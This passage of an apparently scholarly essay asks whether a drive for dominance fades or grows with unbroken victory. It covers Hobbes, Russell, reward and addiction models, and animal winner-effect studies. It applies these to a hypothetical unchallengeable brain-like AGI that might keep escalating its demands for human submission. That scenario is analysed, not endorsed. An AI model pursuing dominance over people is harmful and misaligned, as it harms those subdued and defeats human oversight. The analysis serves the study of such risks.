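# Does the drive for dominance fade or grow in an agent that never loses?

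## The question and the two models

The dominance drive is the motivation to have others submit or give way. Its strength varies widely among people, and many animals that live in groups fight or threaten one another for rank. It is less clear what happens to the drive once others submit. It may fade, as hunger does after a meal, or grow, as a craving for a drug can with every dose. The difference matters little for most people and animals, because sooner or later somebody beats them. It matters a lot for a ruler whom nobody can remove, and it would matter for an artificial agent that had such a drive and that nobody could defeat.

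### Dominance, admiration and autonomy

People who want power may want different things. Someone may seek a promotion because they want to give orders, be looked up to, or stop taking orders from a bad manager. Only the desire to give orders and have them obeyed is part of the dominance drive.

Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019), in *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, built scales to measure such wants separately. They defined the dominance motive as a desire to coerce others into doing what one wants, the prestige motive as a desire for admiration and respect, mainly for skill and knowledge, and the leadership motive as a desire to take responsibility for a group and steer it to a common goal. People high in the dominance motive tended towards anger and verbal aggression, and they retaliated more in games about dividing money. The prestige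 motive was associated with fear of losing one's reputation, and the leadership motive with emotional stability and helping. All three were also strongly related to a general desire for power, so a finding about that general desire could reflect any of them.

In their review *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015), Anderson, Hildreth and Howland define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give. The word "voluntary" distinguishes admiration from dominance, because reluctant deference satisfies the dominance drive just as well, and perhaps better. Evidence that people never tire of praise is therefore weak evidence about dominance.

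Autonomy, the wish to be free of others' control, is harder to separate from dominance, because a high position usually brings both freedom and command. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, separated the two in a laboratory game. A player and a passive partner each started with $12.30. The player could spend up to $2 of her own money on the right to change the partner's earnings, within a range that widened as she spent more. Her own earnings were certain apart from what she spent, so the purchase gave her no extra control over her own outcome. About three quarters of the participants bought power more than once. They often bought a wider range than they then used, and many paid as much for control over worthless points as for control over money. It made no difference whether the partner would learn who had been in charge, which counts against admiration as the motive.

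So some people do want control over others for its own sake, but the taste that Gidseg measured is broader than the drive for dominance. The partner offered no resistance to overcome, and 28% of participants only raised their partner's earnings, while 10% only lowered them and 37% did both. In the later rounds, participants also kept buying power that they did not use. This weakly suggests that the desire for power is not quickly satisfied, but a single session at these stakes cannot show much about that.

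### The winner effect

Much of the evidence on whether dominance grows with success comes from studies of the winner effect, in which individuals become more aggressive or more likely to win after a victory. Yan, Smith and colleagues (2024) pooled studies from across the animal kingdom and found that previous winners won about two thirds of their later fights, while previous losers lost about two thirds of theirs. Smith and Dukas (2024) found a similar effect in people. Participants randomly assigned to win the first round of a video game or reading test did better in the next round than those assigned to lose.

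The effect is often brief. Young, Craven and colleagues (2026), in *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, cite durations from 20 minutes in crickets to 48 hours in a killifish. The effect may also be too weak to overcome a weight disadvantage. In their experiment, which had 33 fights between hissing cockroaches, an earlier win made no detectable difference against rivals 10 to 25% heavier, but an experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect.

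Young and colleagues give two main explanations of the winner effect: the winner raises its estimate of its own fighting ability, or rivals pick up some signal from it and back off. *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner-loser effects* (Perkes and Laskowski, 2025) develops the first explanation mathematically. Neither explanation requires the animal to *want* dominance more than before. A boxer who learns that he is good will accept more fights even if his desire to fight has not grown. The winner effect therefore supports the idea of a growing drive only to the extent that it includes a change in motivation.

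### Setpoint and ratchet

In the **setpoint model**, the dominance drive works like hunger. It is active while the agent's rank is below some target and stops when the agent reaches it. Psychologists call this drop in motivation satiation. *Exploring the relationships between dominance behavioral system, mentalization, theory of mind* applies to dominance the general rule that a motivational system turns on in response to cues relevant to its goal and shuts down when the animal achieves the goal or cannot achieve it. Such a drive would be inactive in an animal at the top of a hierarchy, and also in one at the bottom that had given up.

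On the **ratchet model**, each victory strengthens the drive, which does not weaken on its own. The reference chapter *Winner and Loser Effects* describes one version, in which hormonal changes after a victory act as positive feedback on the motivation to compete. The Transmitter article *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies* reports that a mouse's extra aggression after one win fades unless it wins again, but that males that had won ten days in a row were still aggressive after a week alone.

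Two other processes are easy to confuse with these. In habituation, the response to an event weakens with repetition, so a ruler enjoys the hundredth bow less than the first. Unlike a sated ruler, who wants no more bows, a habituated ruler may want deeper ones. A moving setpoint is a target that rises towards whatever the agent has attained, so satisfaction does not last. An agent with a moving setpoint would keep reaching for more, which an observer could mistake for a ratchet even if the agent's drive was never stronger after a victory than before.

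### Where growth could lead, and what could grow

In the two models, the drive for dominance in an agent that keeps winning can switch off, rise to a ceiling and stay there, or rise without limit. Positive feedback alone does not imply limitless growth, though people who speak of power "feeding on itself" tend to assume it does. If every victory strengthens the drive, but each increase is half the size of the one before, the drive grows forever and the total increase never reaches twice the first step. The drive rises without limit only if the increases do not shrink too quickly and nothing else, such as the limits of a nervous system, stops them. Evidence that winning strengthens an animal's drive is therefore evidence against a simple setpoint, but it does not show whether the drive has a ceiling.

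The answer also depends on which aspect of the drive is growing. One possibility is its intensity, meaning how much else the agent will give up to make others submit. Another is its scope, meaning how many people the agent rules, or how many areas of their lives. A third is the depth of submission the agent demands, which can range from giving way in a dispute to obeying every order to performing acts whose only purpose is to humiliate. Reaching the top rank limits none of these. An agent ranked first among a thousand people can still subdue another thousand, or demand more of those it already rules.

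The three also do not have to move together. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651) that power increases "as it proceeds", like a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes. He was writing about means such as riches, reputation and friends, which help a person get more of the same. Each conquest can supply the means for the next, so a ruler whose appetite stayed constant could still expand faster every year, and the growth of the empire would not prove that the ruler's drive was growing.

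### Hobbes: more power to keep what one has

Hobbes also gave one of the two classic explanations of why people who have power seek more. In chapter 11, *Of the Difference of Manners*, he wrote that people in general have a "restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. He argued that people cannot secure what they already have without acquiring more, so the cause is "not always" the hope of greater delight or an inability to be content with moderate power.

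Chapter 13 explains why they cannot. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who feel threatened, so strength never makes anyone safe. The reasonable response is to strike first and master as many others as one can, until one sees no other power great enough to be a danger. This is escalation from insecurity. People seek dominance to protect themselves and would stop needing more once they were safe, though human beings rarely reach that point.

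In the same chapter, Hobbes allowed that some people pursue conquest "farther than their security requires" because they enjoy contemplating their own power. A few such people can make a whole population escalate out of fear, since those who would gladly live within modest bounds must also expand to survive.

He also considered what rulers want once they are secure. In chapter 11 he wrote that kings first secure their power by laws at home and wars abroad, and then a new desire follows. Some want fame from new conquest, others want ease and sensual pleasure, and others want to be admired for their skill in some art. Of these, only the conquerors still need anyone to submit. Hobbes believed that people move from one desire to the next for as long as they live, so he expected secure kings to keep wanting things, though he thought many would want something other than dominance.

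### Russell: more power because power is enjoyable

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell treated the drive for power as an appetite. In *The Impulse to Power*, the opening chapter of his book *Power* (1938), he contrasted human beings with the boa constrictor, which eats and then sleeps until it is hungry again. The human desires for power and glory, he wrote, are "insatiable and infinite", limited only by what people can imagine as possible. In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (1950), he repeated that love of power is insatiable and added that experiencing power greatly increases it.

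Russell held both that the desire for power is insatiable and that it grows with exercise, which are separate claims. No amount of power will end an insatiable desire, but its strength might stay the same. A desire that grows with exercise is a ratchet, but it might still have a ceiling. Together the claims describe escalation from appetite, in which the agent takes more power because it enjoys having power, and enjoys it more with practice. On depth, Russell argued in the lecture that power over people shows itself in making them do what they would rather not do, so a boss who loves power gets more satisfaction from refusing a request for leave than from granting it. If he was right, willing obedience gives such a person little satisfaction, and they have a reason to keep asking for things that others are less willing to do.

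Russell offered thin evidence that the love of power grows with exercise. He cited well-to-do ladies before 1914, whose pleasure in ordering servants about increased with age, and autocrats who became more tyrannical over time. Both might have changed for other reasons. His earlier chapter contains another explanation for the character of powerful people. He argued that where power is open to all, those who most desire it are the most likely to get it. Their love of power may therefore have been exceptional before they held any. He added that people differ greatly in how much they desire power, and that love of ease, pleasure and sometimes approval restrains the desire.

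### What each predicts for an agent that is already secure

The historical record of rulers fits either explanation much of the time. A dictator who has his ministers shot may do so because he fears them or because he enjoys it. The two explanations predict different behavior once the danger is gone. If insecurity drives the escalation, the agent should stop conquering after it defeats its last serious rival, and should leave people who pose no threat in peace. If appetite drives it, the agent should keep extending its rule, with no threats left to distract it, and may treat the harmless worst of all, since they are the easiest to subdue.

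Both predictions need qualification. Hobbes's stopping point depends on what the agent sees, and he thought that people want to secure their future desires for ever. An agent that planned centuries ahead could count rivals who do not yet exist and never judge itself safe. Russell allowed one stopping point, since he said that nothing short of omnipotence could satisfy the love of power completely. An all-powerful agent might be the one case in which the infinite desire he described is satisfied, but it might not be if a more capable agent can also imagine more.

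On Hobbes's argument, no human being is ever safe, so humans can't provide a proper test of this question. A better test case is an *unchallengeable agent*, an idealised agent that wins every contest and that no rival or coalition can displace. The nearest candidate that anyone has described in detail is a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn as the human brain does. Steven Byrnes's *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised January 2026) divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that steers the learning by sending it rewards. In an artificial agent, a reward function would do the steering by scoring what happens to the agent, which determines what the agent learns to want. Built-in drives are components of that function. Byrnes expects human social drives, including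 the drive for status, to be absent unless developers put them in, so the question here is what a dominance drive would do in such an agent if it had one.

In animals, defeat helps keep the drive for dominance in check. Animals that lose become more likely to lose again, and few win for long without a loss, so we can learn little from their behaviour about where an endless run of victories would lead. On the setpoint model, an agent that never loses never drops below its target, so nothing switches its drive back on. On the ratchet model, nothing ever lowers that agent's drive. A third possibility fits neither model. In many models of learning, the learner changes in response to prediction error, the difference between the reward it received and the reward it expected. An agent that fully expects to win has no prediction error when it wins, so its victories might in time stop changing its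 drive.

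## What simple models predict for an agent that always wins

Simple arithmetic can show how an endless run of victories would affect motivation in five models, drawn from research on hunger, animal hierarchies, learning and addiction. The models give different results. Only one began as a model of dominance, and it describes the ability to win more than the desire to win. Applying them to the dominance drive is an analogy, but a useful one because it shows which assumptions lead to which outcome.

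### Drive reduction

An old idea in psychology is that things are rewarding because they relieve a need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, formalized this idea mathematically. In their model, an animal has a setpoint for everything its body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. The drive is the distance between its current state and the setpoint, and an outcome's reward is how much it reduces that distance. The formula for distance can be adjusted, but a convenient choice for a single need is the square of the gap, which makes the same reduction in the gap worth more to an animal in greater need.

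Suppose an agent is three ranks below its target, so its drive is 3² = 9. A win that lifts it one rank reduces the drive to 4, giving a reward of 5. The next two wins give rewards of 3 and 1 and bring the agent to its target. Further wins give no reward, and could even give a negative one. Keramati and Gutkin's formula treats a surplus like a shortage, so a win that carried the agent one rank past its target would give a reward of −1. This makes sense for water but is doubtful for rank, since someone content to be second in command might not mind being first. Either way, the agent has no reason to seek a fourth win.

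The total reward is also limited. Call the drive at the start D₀ and the drive after the nth contest Dₙ. The rewards are D₀ − D₁, D₁ − D₂ and so on, so when they are added the intermediate drives cancel, leaving D₀ − Dₙ. The drive is a squared distance and cannot be negative, so the total can never exceed D₀, which is 9 in the example, however many contests the agent wins. Metoyer (2026) proved in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that the limit also holds for an agent that cares less about later rewards, though what real agents learn from such a reward is a separate question.

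A need for dominance might return after it is satisfied, as hunger does. In Metoyer's version, the needs grow by a fixed amount at every step, and total reward stays limited because the formula subtracts reward for that growth. Suppose an agent's sense of its own rank falls by 1 each day. The agent loses 1 unit of reward from the drop and gains 1 back by winning, so its total never rises. It still has to win every day, because without wins it would lose 1 unit on the first day, 3 on the second and 5 on the third. The limit on total reward therefore doesn't limit the number of wins. This agent would keep subduing others at a constant rate, much as people keep eating, without wanting more wins per day.

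The limit disappears if the reward includes the relief but not the growth. The agent then gains 1 a day for as long as it lives, and it can gain more by letting frustration build before it wins. Three daily wins give a total reward of 3, but three wins after three days of abstinence give 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

A setpoint agent may also act before it has any need. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Their model reproduces this early response because it treats preventing a deviation as being as good as correcting one. In the same way, an agent that expected a challenge to its rank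 could build up a margin in advance. Hobbes described this kind of escalation from insecurity, and it can happen without any appetite for power beyond a fixed target. An agent that knew it could not be challenged would have no reason to build up that margin.

One way such an agent might fail to stop is by misjudging its own satisfaction. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water that they drank, but not for water that went straight into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the mouth provides an estimate of how much a drink will help, and that animals are rewarded according to this estimate. They explain the appeal of calorie-free sweeteners as an overestimate of this kind. If an agent took its reward from signs of submission, such as bows or apologies, and these did nothing for its sense of rank, every bow would remain rewarding. The proof would not apply to this agent, because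 it covers only rewards that match real changes in the need.

Winning may also be pleasant in itself. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating of rich food by adding a bonus T that does not depend on need. With T = 2, the first win past the target gives a reward of −1 + 2 = 1 and the next gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the agent stops one win past the target. Their simulated eater likewise settled above its setpoint.

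If an agent also enjoys the activity itself, a setpoint stops it only because overshooting is penalized. An eater that slightly enjoys eating would end up somewhat overweight, but a top-ranked agent that slightly enjoys winning would keep fighting forever. It cannot rise any further, so each victory leaves its distance from the setpoint unchanged and still brings the full enjoyment of winning. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument that a dominance drive with a setpoint would switch off.

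### Accumulation with a leak

The simplest ratchet model adds a fixed amount w to the drive at each win. If a fraction d of the drive decays each round, growth slows as the drive gets bigger. With w = 1 and d = 0.2, the drive goes 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and reaches about 4.5 after ten wins. If the agent kept winning forever, its drive would be strong but would level off at w/d = 5, where the decay equals the gain.

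The result changes if the leak has a maximum. Suppose the drive never loses more than 0.5 in a round, however large it is. Each win then leaves it at least 0.5 higher than before, so it grows without limit. At low levels the two kinds of leak can be almost identical, so an experimenter who saw only the first few wins might not be able to tell them apart.

Both kinds appear in research on animal hierarchies. In *Mathematical Model of Self-Organizing Hierarchies in Animal Societies*, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1996) model how paper wasps that start out equal sort themselves into ranks. Each wasp has a "force" F, which rises by 1 when the wasp wins and falls by 1 when it loses. The wasp with more force is more likely to win, so small early differences grow. Between fights, each wasp's force drifts back towards zero by μ tanh(F) per round, with μ = 0.1. The function tanh(F) is close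 to F when F is small and levels off at 1 when F is large, so the drift never exceeds 0.1 per round.

The force of a wasp that fought and won every round would therefore grow by at least 0.9 each time, without limit. If the wasp instead lost a tenth of its force each round, its force would level off at 10. Bonabeau and colleagues thought an upper limit on the loss was plausible but called the choice largely arbitrary, and they did not make it to demonstrate runaway growth.

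Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, compared the rule with a proportional leak and found that under the rule, differences in status grew until the computation broke down. When they adjusted the settings to prevent this, status still reached the tens or hundreds of thousands, which they considered unrealistic. Miyaguchi, Miki and Hamada (2020), in *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation*, used the proportional leak. They justified including a leak by citing experiments in which fish often formed a different hierarchy when reunited after a long separation. Those experiments show that animals forget, but not whether a large force leaks faster than a small one.

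An even simpler rule lets fitness drop at a constant rate r, whatever its level. Ben-Naim and Redner solved this version exactly in *Dynamics of Social Diversity*, for a population in which the fitter side always wins. Everybody's fitness stays finite when r is at least 1, but when r is below 1, the fitness of those at the top grows as (1 − r)t, where t is time. With r = 0.5, their fitness reaches about 2,000 after 4,000 units of time and keeps growing.

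If fitness declines at a constant rate, eliminating defeats by weaker rivals can start runaway growth that occasional defeats had prevented. In Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner's *On The Structure of Competitive Societies*, the fitter side wins with probability p, fitness declines at rate r, and top fitness grows as (p − r)t. If r is 0.5, raising p from 0.75 to 1 doubles the speed of growth. If r is 0.8, the same change allows some agents to rise indefinitely when none could before. If the decline is instead proportional to fitness, eliminating these defeats only moves the agent closer to its ceiling.

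These results may not concern desire. Force in the wasp model mainly determines who wins, although Bonabeau and colleagues allow that it may also make a wasp seek more fights. Even if force grows without limit, its effect on the wasp's behavior levels off. In one of their standard settings, a wasp whose force exceeds its opponent's by 5 wins 99.3% of the time, and a lead of 10 raises this to 99.995%. Their formula for willingness to fight levels off in a similar way. A drive could therefore keep growing and make little difference to what an agent does. It would be dangerous only if the agent weighed it directly against other goals, so that twice the drive justified sacrificing twice as much of them.

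### Prediction-error learning

Many models of learning give an agent an expected value V for each action. After each outcome, V becomes V + a(R − V), where R is the reward received, R − V is the prediction error and a is the learning rate. If a victory is worth R = 1 and a = 0.3, V rises from zero to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 over the first three wins and reaches 0.97 after ten. The prediction error shrinks from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49 and approaches zero, so the agent learns less from each win and eventually almost nothing.

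The agent would go on dominating others with full but constant motivation, because it acts on V, and V stays at 1. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) gives the example of a soda machine. Someone who pays and gets the can they expected still enjoys the drink and will use the machine again, but has no reason to revise their opinion of it. To predict boredom, the model would need a further assumption, such as habituation or a separate reward for novelty.

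Defeats matter little. One loss takes V from 1 to 0.7, and a few wins reverse most of that drop. An agent that wins nine contests out of ten has an average V of 0.9, so removing its last defeats increases its motivation by about a tenth and makes a runaway drive no more likely.

The value an agent learns to place on winning is limited by the reward for a victory, so whether it levels off depends on whether that reward is fixed. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 when a rival retreats and 2 when it makes the rival kneel. After enough experience of both, it will value making the rival kneel at 2 and prefer it. The reward function favored this outcome from the start, and the agent needed time to learn that. Somebody watching its demands grow might instead think that each victory was making it want more dominance.

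The model also fits some of what neuroscientists know about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Dopamine cells fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. As the animal learns which signal predicts the reward, the burst comes at the signal instead. By analogy, an agent sure of winning would get no burst from the victory itself, but would still get one from an unexpected opportunity to dominate someone.

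### A reward signal that cannot be predicted away

Some drugs raise dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expects it. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) models the effect on a learner that treats dopamine as its prediction error. For a single action, the model in effect sets the error to the larger of R − V + D and D, where R is the reward, V is the predicted reward, and D is the drug's direct effect. The error can never fall below D, so each dose registers as better than expected, however well the user predicts it.

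His simulation used R = 1 and D = 0.025. If the learning rate is 0.3 as before, V passes 1 on the eleventh dose and then rises by 0.0075 with each further dose. It reaches 2 after about 144 doses and 8.4 after a thousand. A drug effect one fortieth the size of the ordinary reward can therefore, over time, raise the drug's value to many times the reward it gives.

V keeps rising because the error has a floor above zero. If the drug only added 0.025 to the reward, V would climb to 1.025 and stay there. So an unusually good feeling from victory would not be enough to keep its value rising. Part of that feeling would have to act as a surprise even when the win was fully expected.

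In the model, even with unlimited growth, the user can still choose a large enough alternative over the drug. However, the user's sensitivity to cost changes with use. For the dominance drive, this would be growth in intensity.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values increase without limit, since the body compensates for repeated doses. He tried a version in which all rewards and drug effects shrink by 1% with each dose. With the numbers above, the increases from D then add up to no more than 0.75, so a small change in how effects fade is again enough to give V a ceiling, in this case 1.75. The simulated user behaved much as before.

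Experiments have given the theory mixed support. In one that Redish describes in the 2021 chapter, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results did not fit.

Another test used blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone is then added to the light, the animal learns little about the tone because the food brings no prediction error. A drug with a permanent error signal should not show blocking, but in the first tests it did. A later experiment with nicotine found blocking in most rats. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show it, although they showed normal blocking for food.

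Redish suggests that setpoint models may describe most animals that take drugs, but that addiction in a minority works differently. If dominance is similar, winning might satisfy most individuals but keep strengthening the drive in a few. Averages would then be poor evidence about those few, who matter most.

It is also unclear whether victories can cause runaway growth at all. According to the review *Disordered gambling*, Redish's mechanism seems to work for drugs but not for natural behavior, because it relies on stimulating dopamine from outside. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes a mechanism that needs no drug. In this model, a learner predicts the consequences of its actions with a simplified and inflexible map. When the learner has been resisting temptation, a reward that it could have foreseen still produces a large prediction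 error, and the error persists. The paper applies this mechanism to gambling, gaming and relationships. The mechanism makes runaway growth from victories possible in principle, though nothing in the model suggests that victories are more likely to cause it than other natural rewards, such as meals.

### A moving setpoint

In the drive-reduction model, the target is fixed. In an alternative model, the agent compares what it has with a reference level, which closes a share k of the gap each round. The agent's satisfaction s is how far it is above the reference. If k is 0.1 and the agent starts 10 units above the reference but gains nothing more, its satisfaction falls to 9 after one round, 8.1 after two, and about half its starting value after seven.

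To stay equally satisfied, the agent must rise as fast as the reference does, which is k times s per round. Here that is one extra unit each round, or 100 after a hundred rounds. Growth accelerates only if the agent cares about ratios, so that satisfaction depends on having twice as much as the reference instead of ten units more. With the same k of 0.1, now applied to the logarithm of the ratio, keeping a ratio of two requires growth of about 7% per round. Demands then double every ten rounds and grow about a thousandfold in a hundred.

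Habituation can therefore either end the pursuit or raise the agent's demands, depending on how much the agent must give up for each increase. If it gives up c for each unit of increase, then it gives up c × k × s per round to maintain satisfaction s. This is worthwhile when c is less than 1/k, which is 10 in this example.

A human ruler who demands more submission usually meets more resistance, which at some point outweighs the benefit of the extra submission. An agent that no one could challenge would meet no effective resistance, so demanding more might have almost no downside. The same habituation that made the ruler give up would lead the agent to keep increasing its demands until it had nothing larger to demand. After that, its satisfaction would fade whatever it did.

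An agent that has lost interest in gaining more may still resist losing what it has. Once its reference has caught up with its position, the agent gets no satisfaction from that position, but it would still defend it, because losing 10 units would put it 10 below the reference.

The best evidence for such a process comes from drug studies. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes rats that could give themselves cocaine for either one hour or six hours a day. The rats with six hours took more cocaine from day to day, and the minimum electrical brain stimulation needed to reward them also rose. This threshold rose before their cocaine intake did, and it did not return to normal between sessions. Neither the threshold nor intake rose in the rats with one hour a day.

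The result suggests that breaks matter as much as the drug does. A reference that recovers between rewards stays close to where it began. In the model in *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, the reward setpoint deteriorates while a person behaves in maladaptive ways and recovers when they behave in healthy ones. If an agent won without pause, its reference would have no time to recover.

### How to tell the models apart

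| Model | Course over an endless run of wins | Assumption that decides the outcome | Effect of a long rest from contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction | Reward falls to zero at the target, or wins continue at a steady rate if the need grows back | Victory has no appeal beyond closing the gap | No change, or a stronger drive if the need grows back |
| Accumulation with a leak | Drive rises to w/d, or for ever if the leak has a maximum below w | Whether a larger drive leaks faster | Weaker drive |
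| Prediction-error learning | Drive rises to the worth of a victory and stays there | The reward for a victory stays the same | No change |
| Signal that cannot be predicted away | Drive rises without limit | Part of the signal survives perfect prediction and does not fade with use | No change |
| Moving setpoint | Satisfaction fades, or demands rise by k × s per round | Whether larger demands are available at a bearable price | Smaller victories satisfy again |

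A rest from contests is an especially useful test because the models disagree even about the direction of its effect. Bonabeau and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the top-ranking female from a wasp colony. She always regained her rank after absences of up to 24 hours, but the longer she was away, the more frequent and severe her encounters with subordinates were on her return. This could reflect a need that builds up during deprivation, or equally, the subordinates could have become bolder while she was gone and given her more to fight about.

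Offering the agent victories of different sizes would show whether its drive has grown (a ratchet) or its setpoint has risen. If its drive has grown, the agent should work harder for any victory, large or small, whereas a higher setpoint should make it indifferent to small victories but still willing to work for large ones. Historical evidence consists largely of records of demands, which alone would not distinguish the two.

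How long an accumulating drive takes to fade shows what kind of leak it has. Under the proportional leak with d = 0.2, the drive takes about seven rounds to fall back to 1, whether the agent has won ten times or a hundred. Under Bonabeau and colleagues' rule, it takes about 80 rounds after ten wins and about 890 after a hundred. Comparing one win with ten does not distinguish the two rules, because the effect of ten wins lasts longer under both.

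A blocking experiment could test whether a victory still produces a prediction error when the animal fully expects it. An experimenter would first teach the animal that a light means certain victory, then add a tone to the light, and later test whether the animal had learned anything about the tone. If it had, the expected victory would still be producing an error.

The hardest claim to establish is that the drive has no ceiling. A drive that gains 1 per win and loses 1% of its value per round has a ceiling of 100. Starting from zero, it reaches 9.6 after ten wins, while a drive that loses nothing reaches 10. Few experimenters could measure motivation precisely enough to detect that difference, and seeing the first drive level off would take hundreds of consecutive wins.

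## Animal experiments on repeated victory

Most animal experiments on winning give an animal one to three victories, and a series of experiments with mice gives each animal about twenty, at one a day. Finding a ceiling would take hundreds of contests, but these experiments can still show how fast the effect of a win fades and whether later wins add to it. Their main weakness is that they measure aggression, which can rise without any change in the dominance drive if an animal is more confident or still worked up from its last fight.

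### How long the effect of a win lasts

In *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, Rillich and Stevenson (2011) ran knockout tournaments between male field crickets of equal weight. They scored each fight from 0, when the crickets avoided each other, to 6, when they grappled and bit. With 5 minutes between rounds, the typical fight lasted 6 seconds in the first round, 8 in the second and 11 in the third, and nearly all third-round fights scored 6.

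When Rillich and Stevenson left 20 minutes between rounds of the knockout tournament, fights no longer escalated. Typical fights lasted 7, 6 and 5 seconds in successive rounds. Removing losers could make later rounds fiercer even if winning didn't change the animals, but this tournament removed losers in the same way, so their removal alone doesn't seem to explain the escalation.

The experimenters also tried to separate the effect of winning from that of exertion. Some crickets twice met a recently beaten rival that ran away without fighting. Others fought twice, but the experimenters stopped each fight after 4 seconds, before either cricket had won. Both groups later fought for more than twice as long as inexperienced crickets. So neither fighting nor winning is necessary for a cricket to become more aggressive, and some of the winner effect may be leftover arousal. A drug that blocks octopamine,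 the insect counterpart of noradrenaline, abolished the effect. That would fit arousal, but octopamine is also involved in reward learning in insects, so the drug result doesn't settle whether arousal is responsible.

The effect lasts much longer in mosquitofish. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, Zang, Chung and colleagues (2024) housed each male for 24 hours with either a smaller male, to make him a winner, or a larger one, to make him a loser. Each male then had to swim past a larger rival in a transparent cylinder to reach females. Winners were more likely than losers to set off and to reach the females. The two groups did not differ when the cylinder was empty or held a juvenile. A week later, the gap between winners and losers had not detectably declined.

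Each group had 23 pairs of fish, so the experiment could have missed a moderate decline. It also compared winners only with losers, so the lasting difference might come from timid losers instead of bold winners. The fish spent the week alone, without any contest that could have changed their behavior.

| Animal | How long the effect lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Field cricket | Gone after 20 minutes, though earlier estimates were 1 to 6 hours | Rillich and Stevenson |
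| Rusty crayfish | 20 minutes | Zang and colleagues |
| Pumpkinseed sunfish | 15 to 60 minutes | Zang and colleagues |
| Jumping spider | 1 hour | Rillich and Stevenson |
| Rodents | 2 to 6 days | Rillich and Stevenson |
| Mosquitofish | At least 7 days | Zang and colleagues |
| Another crayfish, *Procambarus* | 10 days | Zang and colleagues |
| Mangrove killifish | 48 hours in one study, over a month in another | Young and colleagues; Zang and colleagues |
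| Lobster cockroach | Disappeared and came back within 5 weeks | Young and colleagues |

Estimates of how long the effect of a win lasts can differ more than tenfold within a species, so the method clearly matters. But in many species the effect fades within hours or days, which is evidence against the idea that each win raises the drive for dominance permanently. The drive could still grow in an animal that wins again before the effect has faded, as the crickets did at 5-minute intervals.

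### Whether later wins add to the first

The cricket tournaments had only three rounds, and by the third, fierceness had already reached the top of the scale used to measure it. Other experiments suggest that the effect of repeated wins can level off quickly.

Male olive fruit flies fight over leaves, which they use as mating territories. In *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* (2015), Benelli, Desneux and colleagues matched inexperienced males against males that had won once or twice. Males with one win were more successful than inexperienced males. Males with two wins were no more successful and fought no more intensely than males with one, but their fights lasted longer.

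These flies were probably not responding to victory, since males that had lost twice also fought harder and won more often than beginners. Practice seems to matter more than winning in this species, and better fighting after two defeats is unlikely to reflect a stronger drive for dominance.

A hamster that has just attacked one intruder attacks the next one sooner. In *The time course of attack priming effects in female golden hamsters*, Potegal and Popken found that this readiness returned to normal over 24 hours and that successive attacks had no cumulative effect. They suggested that each attack "resets" the animal's aggressive state. If so, a hamster is about as ready to fight after its fifth attack as after its first, contrary to the accumulation models.

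Börchers, Carl and colleagues (2023), in *An appetite for aggressive behavior?*, followed 23 rats over four daily sessions. In each session, a rat spent ten minutes with an unfamiliar rat of the same sex that weighed about 30% less. By the fourth day the rats attacked much sooner than on the first, but neither the number of attacks nor the time spent on aggression had risen. A growing drive should probably have raised those as well. The rats may have learned what to expect in the test compartment and so needed less time to assess the other rat. But four days is too short to rule out slow growth.

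### When animals have had enough

A drive that works like hunger should weaken after enough fighting and recover after a break. In their review *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*, Falkner and Lin (2014) report this pattern in several species. Aggressive animals start fewer attacks as fighting goes on, then attack more again after a long interval without it. The review cites a 1974 study by Connor, in which aggression in house mice waned and recovered, and a 1984 study by Potegal on how long female golden hamsters stay satiated.

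Attacking once can make a hamster more ready to fight, but attacking repeatedly makes it less ready. Similarly, the first few bites of a meal can increase a person's appetite before the rest of the meal satisfies it.

An animal may attack less because it is sated, tired, or habituated to a particular opponent. Introducing a new opponent would help identify habituation, since a habituated animal should attack the newcomer, while a tired or sated one should not. To separate tiredness from satiation, an experimenter could check whether the animal would still work for something else, such as food.

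Rats that kill mice show a similar pattern, although this is predation and not a contest for rank. Van Hemel and Myer, in *Satiation of mouse killing by rats in an operant situation*, let rats summon mice at their own pace. The rats averaged more than 30 kills before they went 15 minutes without summoning another mouse. In a ten-hour session, four rats killed heavily at first and later killed an average of 41 more mice in occasional bursts.

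An animal's drive for dominance could be sated by each day's wins and still grow over weeks. To test this, experimenters need animals that win day after day.

### Mice that win every day for three weeks

The closest animal case to an unchallengeable agent comes from Natalia Kudryavtseva's laboratory in Novosibirsk, Russia. *Altered Hippocampal Neurogenesis and Amygdalar Neuronal Activity in Adult Mice* (Smagin, Park et al., 2015) describes the procedure. Two male mice of equal weight live in one cage, separated by a transparent partition with holes, so they can see, hear and smell each other. Once a day the experimenters remove the partition for ten minutes. Within two or three fights, one mouse is clearly dominant.

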